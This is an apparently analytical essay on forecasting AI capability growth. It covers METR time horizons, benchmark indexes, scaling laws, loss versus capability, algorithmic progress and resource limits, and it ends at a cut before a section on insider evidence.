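A test measures a model's horizon well if it has many shorter tasks that the model usually completes and many longer ones that it usually fails. As models improve, the test runs out of tasks that they fail, which is called saturation. As a simplified example, suppose a test's longest tasks all take ten hours, each model attempts each of these once, and *β* is known to be 0.86.

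| Ten-hour tasks solved | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 16 hours | 5 to 53 hours |
| 120 of 200 | 16 hours | 11 to 23 hours |
| 19 of 20 | about 300 hours | 36 to more than 20,000 hours |

Adding tasks of the same length improves the estimate of a model's time horizon while the model still fails many of them. A model that solves 19 of 20 could have almost any horizon above a day and a half, because the estimate depends on a single failure. Determining its horizon would require longer tasks, which are expensive to create and to time.

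When a model can do nearly all the tasks in a test, its estimated horizon also depends more on the shape of the fitted curve. METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this assumed better performance than the model's real results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it drops to 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced the estimate to just over seven hours, mostly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the estimate by only 5–10%.

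In March METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected recent models most, which lowered some of their horizons by up to 20%. On May 8 it added Claude Mythos Preview to the graph, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian wrote in October that the series ends with that model. METR's current test therefore cannot show whether the horizon has passed 24 hours or 100, so neither of Cotra's forecasts can be properly scored.

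The same problem has arisen in a related series of measurements. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the length of tasks that models can do without writing out intermediate steps. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the paper's 37 benchmarks, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5, and the usual curve no longer fit the results.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

One way to deal with saturation is to keep adding harder benchmarks and link them to the old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with Ho and colleagues' formula, in which the log-odds of a model's score depend on the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. Some models need to be tested on both old and new benchmarks, but no model has to be tested on all of them.

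Suppose an old model has taken only an easy test, a new model has taken only a hard one, and a model that came between them has taken both.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | – |
| Middle model | 88% | 27% |
| New model | – | 73% |

If the easy test has a difficulty of 0 and both tests have a slope of 1, the old model's capability is 0, since 50% has log-odds of 0, and the middle model's is 2. The middle model's 27% on the hard test has log-odds of −1, so that test has a difficulty of 3. The new model's 73% on the same test has log-odds of +1, which puts its capability at 4. The old and new models have no test in common, but the formula predicts that the new one would score 98% on the easy test and the old one 5% on the hard test.

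The result depends on the middle model. If its developer had trained it specially for the hard test and it had scored 50%, the test's estimated difficulty would be 2, and the new model's estimated capability would drop to 3 even though its own score had not changed. The real index includes many more models and benchmarks, which makes it less sensitive to any one of them. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, explains that analysts can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks.

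ECI points are harder to interpret than hours. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model with 160 points is not 7% better than one with 150. A single number also doesn't show how a model's performance differs between kinds of work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an internal Anthropic model that was only 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on the company's index, about a month of progress, but did far better than earlier models on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers.

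Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, includes the company's internal tests, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. The two indexes can also rise at different rates. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index gives more weight to programming and multi-step work, while Epoch AI's depends more on progress in mathematics.

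### Where to put the break

A trend break is a lasting change in the rate at which scores change. An analyst can look for one by fitting one straight line to the scores up to a chosen date and another to the scores after it. The choice of date can greatly affect the result.

Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. The AECI scores of Anthropic's earlier models had followed a fairly straight line, and Mythos Preview scored well above that line. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports the results for two possible break points.

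| Break placed at | Points per year before | Points per year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

Both rows use the same scores. If the break is at Opus 4.6, the second line covers only two months and depends almost entirely on one new model. If the break is at Opus 4.5, the second line covers four and a half months and must also fit Opus 4.6, which had shown no jump. If the two lines are extended for a year, they end up 39 points apart, which is about two and a half years of progress at the old rate.

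An analyst who chooses the date of the break after seeing the scores will also tend to overestimate the speed-up. Scores vary even around a steady trend, and a line that starts just before an unusually high score will be steep. The analyst could avoid this by choosing the date in advance, for example the date when a company adopted a new training method.

Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back near the earlier trend line. This counts against the idea that every Anthropic model was now improving four times as fast. The jump still stands, because Mythos Preview was the better model. According to leaked information cited in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Mythos Preview also belonged to a new class of larger models, so Opus 4.7 was not a straightforward successor.

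If Mythos Preview had been a one-off, the earlier trend would have reached its score in about late October 2026, so models from the second half of the year were the test of whether the rate had changed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR has since studied Anthropic's scores, including those of unreleased models, and estimates that the AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. This supports a lasting acceleration, though at a rate much closer to the lower figure in the table. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

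### Schrittwieser's case for following the trend

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on AlphaGo at DeepMind, published an essay called *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He compared discussion of AI to the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people ignored how fast cases were multiplying. He argued that people similarly saw AI make mistakes in programming or design and concluded that it would never do such work as well as a person.

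Schrittwieser used METR's time horizons to show steady progress on software tasks. For other kinds of work he used GDPval, an OpenAI test in which experts compare AI's work with that of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. The best models' work was already close to the professionals'. He thought it would be very surprising if such consistent progress suddenly stopped. He predicted that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026, that at least one would match human experts in many industries by the end of that year, and that models would often outperform experts by the end of 2027.

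The eight-hour prediction did well if it meant a 50% horizon on METR's tasks. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon in February was about 12 hours, or slightly under eight without the public tasks. At 80% reliability, however, the longest horizon METR had measured by May was about three hours. A manager who wanted to leave a model alone for a day would probably care more about the 80% figure.

Schrittwieser's argument is a good answer to people who infer a permanent limit from the mistakes AI makes now. He also avoided the error of extending exponential growth by eye as if it were linear. But his essay gave little evidence about how long the growth would last. His critics have focused on that gap and on whether METR's tasks resemble ordinary work.

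### Curves that fit the same data

A common reply is that real-world exponential growth eventually slows, so the whole path looks like an S. In a simple S-curve, the growth rate is the initial rate multiplied by (1 − *h*/*K*), where *h* is the horizon and *K* is the ceiling. Growth is still 99% as fast as at the beginning when the horizon is 1% of the ceiling, 90% as fast at 10%, and half as fast at 50%. Data from the early part of an S-curve therefore contain almost no information about where the ceiling is.

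METR argues against fitting an S-curve to its own data, partly because small changes in the scores would produce very different ceilings. It also says it has seen no sign of a slowdown. The same sensitivity makes it hard to rule out an S-curve, and the one that predicted an imminent plateau in early 2026 failed because it put the ceiling in the wrong place.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits four curves to METR's revised data: steady exponential growth, two kinds of faster-than-exponential growth, and an S-curve. All four fit about equally well. The table shows when each would reach a 50% horizon of one month and one of 125 years, which some forecasters associate with fully automated programming.

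| Shape of growth | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Faster than exponential (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Faster than exponential (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

Excluding the S-curve, the dates projected from the different curve shapes are within a year of one another for the one-month horizon and up to two and a half years apart for the 125-year horizon. METR replied that its data go back to 2019 and that some of the shapes would probably fit the earlier models badly. Moss then added the older models and still could not distinguish between the shapes, although a visible bend around 2024 made it hard to fit any single smooth curve to all the data.

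That bend could be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 essay, argued that horizons had been growing about tenfold a year since 2024 because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, and that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once such training took up a large part of their computing power. Even if the old pace then returned, two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave horizons about ten times as long as they would have been without the speed-up. A reader pointed out that the 80% horizons already seemed to have returned to their earlier slope after o3. The 50% and 80% trends had previously moved together, so some of the recent growth in the 50% figures may be measurement error.

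### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program to mark the answer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) observes that reinforcement learning works best on this kind of task. Much ordinary work involves other people, changing circumstances or goals that nobody has fully specified.

Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved about as fast on both. If that holds more widely, messiness delays the trend rather than stopping it. For example, if models could handle only tasks a tenth as long in messy work, they would be about two years behind there, assuming the length of tasks they can handle doubles every seven months. The evidence is limited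 because METR could include only tasks that a program could grade.

People who know a project often judge AI's work more harshly than automated tests do. METR's *Notes* describes a March 2026 study in which maintainers of software projects reviewed code changes by recent AI agents. The changes had passed automated tests, but the maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

METR (2026) says that time horizons can differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. At a seven-month doubling time, that is a lag of three to four years. On another test, which used paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed, and METR doesn't know why. Price should roughly reflect the time a job takes,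 so METR's method may not work on that test at all.

METR's choice of tasks may also affect the trend. Like most people who design benchmarks, its researchers mainly create tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. A test of such tasks will probably show progress over the next two years, even if AI isn't improving at the work the designers left out as far too hard.

### How far ahead the line is useful

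METR's own record gives some idea of how well a series predicts the near future. In the nine months after METR first published the trend, the longest horizon grew about sixfold. The long-run trend, with a doubling time of seven months, would have predicted growth of 2.4 times, too low by a factor of about two and a half. The more recent trend, which METR had mentioned as a possibility, had a doubling time of four months and would have predicted 4.8 times, which is fairly close. A forecast of no change would have been much less accurate than either.

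The trend line is much weaker evidence about work for which nobody has recorded a score above zero. On the screen-based tasks, even short horizons were measurable, so METR could track them from model to model. Nobody has a comparable series for running a department or deciding which scientific question is worth ten years of study. A forecaster could assume that such work will follow the software trend after some delay, but the software data can't be used to estimate that delay.

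Even for software, the trend line doesn't show why models improved. It uses only scores and dates, and larger training runs, more computing time on each task or more practice on similar problems could all produce the same slope. Researchers can learn a little more from failed attempts. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later o1. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did this in only 2. Giving up too early became more common, rising from 8 failures to 16. These counts suggest what improved between the two models, but not what caused the improvement or whether it would continue.

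Very long horizons are also hard to define. Cotra points out that nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, but a team can divide a year-long software project into parts that take a few weeks each. If AI agents can do the same, a model that handles 80-hour tasks reliably might be able to make progress on projects of almost any size, and its measured horizon could rise suddenly. She doubts this will fully work, because breaking up a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. METR has no tasks that would settle the question.

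Forecasts over several years therefore depend heavily on assumptions that can't be checked against the series. The AI Futures model, a forecast of when AI will automate programming, has a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. According to METR, little data exists to set its value, and changing it can move the predicted date from 2028 to 2050.

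## Forecasts from compute, data and algorithms

To find out why models improve, researchers can train a series of them that differ in only one respect. If they vary only the amount of computing power used in training, they can measure how much a tenfold increase improves performance. They can then combine this result with a developer's plans for computing power to forecast the capabilities of models that don't exist yet. The result can also help them answer questions they couldn't answer from a trend line, such as what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

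### A formula for loss

These experiments mostly measure pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text before any reinforcement learning. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave "chocolate" 50%, its loss on that token is −ln(0.5), or 0.69, and at 25% the loss is 1.39. Researchers average this over a large body of text the model did not see in training.

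A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this loss to the inputs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of weights in the network and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from a finite network and finite data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *E* as 1.69, *A* as 406.4, *B* as 410.7, *α* as 0.34 and *β* as 0.28.

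The table applies the formula to two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, and to an imaginary model with ten times Chinchilla's weights and data.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Loss from finite size | Loss from finite data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| Imaginary model | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.04 | 0.09 | 1.81 |

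Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, which researchers call FLOP. Gopher and Chinchilla therefore needed similar amounts of computing (5.0 × 10^23 and 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP), but Chinchilla used it more efficiently. The imaginary model would need 100 times as much computing as Chinchilla, and the part of its loss above the floor would be about half as large (0.12 instead of 0.25).

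The formula contains no dates, so predicting when a result will arrive also requires a growth rate for training compute. A hundredfold increase takes 3.3 years if compute grows fourfold a year and 6.6 years if it doubles each year. A forecaster can check the formula and the growth rate separately.

### Errors in the early laws, and a successful prediction

Two years before Hoffmann's paper, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that loss fell smoothly as compute, data and model size grew, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. They also advised developers to use most of any extra compute for bigger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended 5.5 times as many weights but only 1.8 times as much text.

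This advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues found that weights and text should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. They traced much of the difference to a setting that controls how quickly training adjusts the weights. Kaplan's team had not matched this setting to the length of each run, which made short runs look worse than they should have. An experiment that varies one input can therefore mislead if another setting should have changed with it.

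In 2024 Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from the graphs in Hoffmann's paper and found that Hoffmann's published numbers fit it poorly. They estimated a floor of about 1.82 instead of 1.69. If they are right, the imaginary model's loss of 1.81 is impossible. The gap between the two formulas' predictions widens for models larger than the ones DeepMind trained, which are the ones a forecaster cares about.

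OpenAI tested the method on GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. These predictions were mostly accurate too, although OpenAI had left out the 15 hardest problems and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

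One test in the same report went against the trend. It described a gamble and its outcome, then asked whether the gamble had been sensible given the odds. Larger models had been doing worse on this than smaller ones, but GPT-4 answered every question correctly.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Loss is an average over millions of tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any particular skill. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted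 it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. If a ten-digit answer gets credit only when every digit is right, and the model's errors are independent, the chance of credit is the product of the chances of getting each digit right. It can therefore rise sharply even while accuracy on each digit improves gradually.

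| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model whose accuracy on single digits rises from 60% to 80% has improved a lot, but it still scores low on whole answers, where every digit must be right. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the sudden jump in its scores became a fairly smooth rise. They also found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps in a large collection of tests came from two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

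This helps forecasters who know what to give partial credit for. Someone who had tracked accuracy on single digits could have predicted the rise in fully correct answers. But people usually need the whole answer to be right, and for a task such as proving a theorem, there may be no agreed way to score a failed attempt. Scoring also doesn't explain every jump. Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks models performed at chance until their loss fell below a certain value, even with a continuous measure.

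Later work has had mixed success in predicting scores. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used small models to predict larger models' loss on a task's answers, and then their accuracy. Training the small models took about 1% of the compute used to train the larger ones. The predictions were within two percentage points on four multiple-choice tests but much less accurate on four others. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed earlier attempts and found that scores followed a simple scaling law in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment, such as the text used to measure loss, could make a trend appear or disappear.

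### Scaling reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needed formulas of its own, since a scaling law for pretraining doesn't cover it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time on the problem for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They found that a model's success rate on held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve as training continued:

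*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*₀/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the success rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *C* is the computing used so far, *C*₀ is the amount needed to get halfway to the ceiling, and *B* sets the steepness. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway after 10,000 chip-hours, with *B* equal to 1. It will reach 56% after 100,000 chip-hours and just under 60% after a million, so the last 900,000 chip-hours add about three points.

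Khatri and colleagues used performance early in a reinforcement learning run of 100,000 GPU-hours to predict performance later in the run. A developer can therefore use early results to decide whether to continue a run. Those results are a poor guide to what reinforcement learning in general can achieve, for two reasons. Some changes to the training method raised the performance ceiling, though many others only helped the model approach the same ceiling faster, so a better method would have a different ceiling. The held-out problems also closely resembled the training problems.

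### When loss stopped tracking capability

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* he argues that loss is the best single measure of progress and that companies should agree on limits based on it. He points out that benchmarks go out of date, whereas researchers have tracked loss in much the same way for years.

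Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He compared the losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

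| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The loss alone would not have revealed OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to o3. The o3 model scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o and 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, but its loss was no lower than GPT-4o's, and GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which this loss doesn't measure. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also improved without a change in loss, scoring 130, 132.9 and 140.5 with a loss of 0.279 each.

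These comparisons come close to being experiments, since the later training changed while the pretraining hardly did. They explain why loss was once such a good guide to what a model could do. At the time, pretraining produced most of the gains. Once another input began to grow quickly, the old relationship no longer held, although loss still measured the same thing. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

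A forecaster who relied on loss would have expected too little progress in 2024 and might have expected too much in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, the same analysis found no comparable acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

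Part of the change could come from how it was measured. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI used a fairly small sample of code, and GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4. Losses from different companies are even harder to compare. Anthropic's figures of around 0.24 and OpenAI's of around 0.76 were measured on different text and in different units, so the lower figures don't mean that Anthropic's models predict better. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's sample, where it scored 0.819.

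Loss and capability both improved during 2026. Between Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June, and its best internal model in November, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and the AECI rose from 169.9 to 186.3. But the AECI gain for a given fall in loss varied. Fable 5.1 gained 4.7 points on Fable 5 while its loss fell by only 0.002, and Fable 5.2 gained another 4.8 points while its loss fell by 0.011. As Mowshowitz points out, almost everything about AI has been improving over time, so a correlation between two of the improvements is weak evidence that one causes the other.

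Pachocki recognises that loss doesn't capture the gains from reasoning, but he defends using it because new abilities have appeared as it fell. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

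GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has a loss of 0.761. OpenAI's public models would reach 0.70 in about five months at the 2026 pace, or in nearly three years at the 2022–2025 pace. The date depends on which trend continues, and even with a correct date, forecasters couldn't infer which abilities would appear at that loss. Pachocki matched the earlier abilities to losses after those abilities had appeared. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which ones would appear at which loss.

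If governments or companies adopted limits on loss, loss might become even less informative. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing the last part of pretraining and making up for it later with reinforcement learning. Customers pay for what the finished model does and never see its loss.

### How fast algorithms improve

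Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less computing, and researchers usually express this progress as the yearly fall in the computing required. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times less computing by 2019, or about 1.7 times less each year.

Language models have improved faster. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers 2012 to 2023, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 22 months. Ho and colleagues' December 2025 work on linking benchmarks found that the computing needed for a fixed level of capability fell about sixfold a year. Forecasts depend heavily on which rate is used. Over three years, the earlier, slower rate would make computing 5 times as effective, compared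 with 23 times for the 2.8-fold rate and 216 times for the sixfold rate.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A benchmark score reflects gains from reinforcement learning that loss doesn't. The estimates also depend on the period. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that growth in computing had contributed more to progress than better algorithms, whereas Kaplan writes that algorithms have dominated in the past few years.

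Outsiders also have to guess how much computing went into each model. Kaplan and McCandlish, who is now Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, often much less, and that people outside the company had usually guessed too high. If analysts thought a model had taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP when it had taken 5 × 10^25, they would attribute to computing a sixfold gain that came from better algorithms. That gain equals a year of algorithmic progress at Ho and colleagues' rate.

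Experiments suggest that the contributions of algorithms and computing are hard to separate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed individual improvements from small modern models to measure how much each contributed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that others from the research literature would add less than another tenfold. Earlier work had put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Most of the difference came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with the amount of computing. New algorithms that behave the same way would be worth less if computing stopped growing.

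### Biological anchors

To predict when AI will gain an ability that no system has yet shown, some forecasters estimate how much computing power the ability would require and when developers will have that much. In 1999, for example, Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 operations a second, extrapolated Moore's law, and predicted human-level AI in 2029.

Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 was a much more detailed version. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains how it worked. Cotra estimated how fast "effective computing" would grow, meaning computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. She estimated how much of it human-level AI would need by taking a weighted average of several guesses based on biology. The lowest was the computation a human brain does as a person grows up, about 10^24 FLOP, and the highest was all the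 computation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41. Her central estimate for the arrival of human-level AI was the early 2050s.

Much of Cotra's report has held up well. She expected AI to improve mainly because companies would spend enormous sums on computing, and she was close on both spending and the price of chips. Her biggest error was assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. According to later data from Epoch AI, the figure was about 200%, a threefold gain.

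A simplified calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, and human-level AI needs ten orders of magnitude more effective compute than the best model of 2020 used.

| Algorithms improve each year by | Effective computing grows each year by | Years to gain ten orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7-fold | 15 |
| 200% | 10.8-fold | 10 |

Cotra's own dates were later than this, partly because she ignored growth in the length of training runs and expected spending to slow eventually.

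Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve too slowly, though her argument looked reasonable. Her main source was the AlexNet study, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for human-level AI because researchers had been working directly on matching AlexNet, whereas nobody could yet work directly on human-level AI. But later research found that algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already found most of the improvements, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

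Nobody can yet check how much computing human-level AI needs, which is the other half of the calculation. Astral Codex Ten says the anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go, but that is an impression. The lowest and highest anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart. Even if effective computing keeps growing 10.8-fold a year, getting from the lowest to the highest will take more than 16 years, so the forecast depends heavily on the weight given to each anchor.

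### Erdil's estimate from the brain

In 2025 Erdil used the brain differently, as proof that the resources it uses are enough for human-level ability. A person performs any mental task with about 10^15 operations a second, learns it with at most about 10^24 operations by the age of 30, and sees a limited amount of data. AI developers can already match this compute and data on most tasks. Erdil concludes that what they lack is a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

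Evolution found that algorithm, and he argues from the laws of thermodynamics that it did so with far less than 10^45 FLOP of useful search. He puts the computing that AI developers had used so far at between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP. Since he has no way of telling where in between the answer lies, he gives every order of magnitude the same chance. He expected the total to grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which is three orders of magnitude out of the 15 between 10^30 and 10^45:

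3 / 15 = 20%

He then halved this to 10% in case the model was wrong, but thought the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

The result changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Chance by 2030, before halving |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Developers had used 10^26 FLOP, not 10^30 | 16% |
| The total grows a hundredfold, not a thousandfold | 13% |
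| The search needs at most 10^41 FLOP | 27% |
| The search needs at most 10^35 FLOP | 60% |

The ceiling of 10^45 matters most and is the least certain. It may be far too high, because researchers can reason about what to try and copy ideas from the brain, whereas evolution searched by random variation. But most of developers' computing has gone into training products rather than searching for new algorithms, so it may be wrong to count it as search at all.

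Giving every order of magnitude an equal chance may be the fairest way to express complete ignorance, but by the end of 2026 forecasters knew more than that. The calculation uses no information about what AI can do, so it would still give 20% if the best models struggled with school algebra instead of proving famous conjectures. The forecast also changes slowly when attempts fail. If developers used another 1.5 orders of magnitude without success, the chance for the next 1.5 would rise only from 10% to 11%.

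Erdil's approach has done better at predicting the order in which AI gains abilities. He expected AI to reach human level first on tasks where it has plenty of data and where evolution gave people no special skill. Scientific reasoning fits both conditions much better than seeing or handling objects. An influential 2023 study of jobs treated the need for scientific skills as a reason to expect less automation, and Erdil argued the opposite. The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence for his view, although it was not a full forecast because he gave no dates.

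### What could end the trend

People often predict that AI progress will slow because some input is about to run out. To estimate when progress will slow, a forecaster needs to know how much of the input developers use now, how fast their use is growing, how much more they could get, and how easily they could replace it.

Electric power illustrates the first three. If a developer's largest training run draws one gigawatt, compute per run grows fourfold a year, and the computing chips do per unit of energy grows 1.4-fold a year, the power needed grows 2.9-fold a year. It reaches 23 gigawatts after three years and 190 after five. The United States uses about 480 gigawatts on average, so this growth can't last long. But a developer can spread a run over several sites or run it for longer. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that runs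 of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be possible by 2030, with power and chip production as the tightest limits. That is 2,000 times 10^26 FLOP, a level most of the Claude models of 2026 stayed below.

Data can also be the limit. In Hoffmann's formula, a model with only 14 trillion tokens to learn from would have a loss of 1.78 even if it were infinitely large. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would use it all up between 2026 and 2032. Progress can continue after that. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text, and in reinforcement learning a model generates much of its own material. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 didn't require better text prediction.

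How far one input can replace another is the hardest part to assess. Suppose that each year compute grows fourfold and algorithms become six times as efficient, so effective compute grows 24-fold. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving as before, progress would continue at 56% of its old rate on a logarithmic scale. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, and some ideas only help in larger models. The rate would fall to 28% if half of algorithmic progress depended on growth in compute, and to zero if all of it did. These cases are hard to tell apart using past data, because compute and algorithmic efficiency have both grown steadily.

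Steady progress may also require more and more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that sustaining Moore's law had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If AI is similar, progress will slow when companies can no longer expand their research teams, unless AI systems do enough of the work.

Companies have the records that would answer some of these questions. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of the date. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, but doesn't say how much each contributed. If larger training runs produced most of the fall, limits on chips and power could end it within a few years. If better algorithms did, it could continue with the chips OpenAI already has.

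## Evidence from inside AI companies

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, Anthropic let METR, an outside organization, examine data on its models, training runs and use of AI, including many records whose contents earlier forecasters had to guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had until October 2025. The assessors thought AI itself was probably responsible for most of the speed-up.

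### What insiders can see

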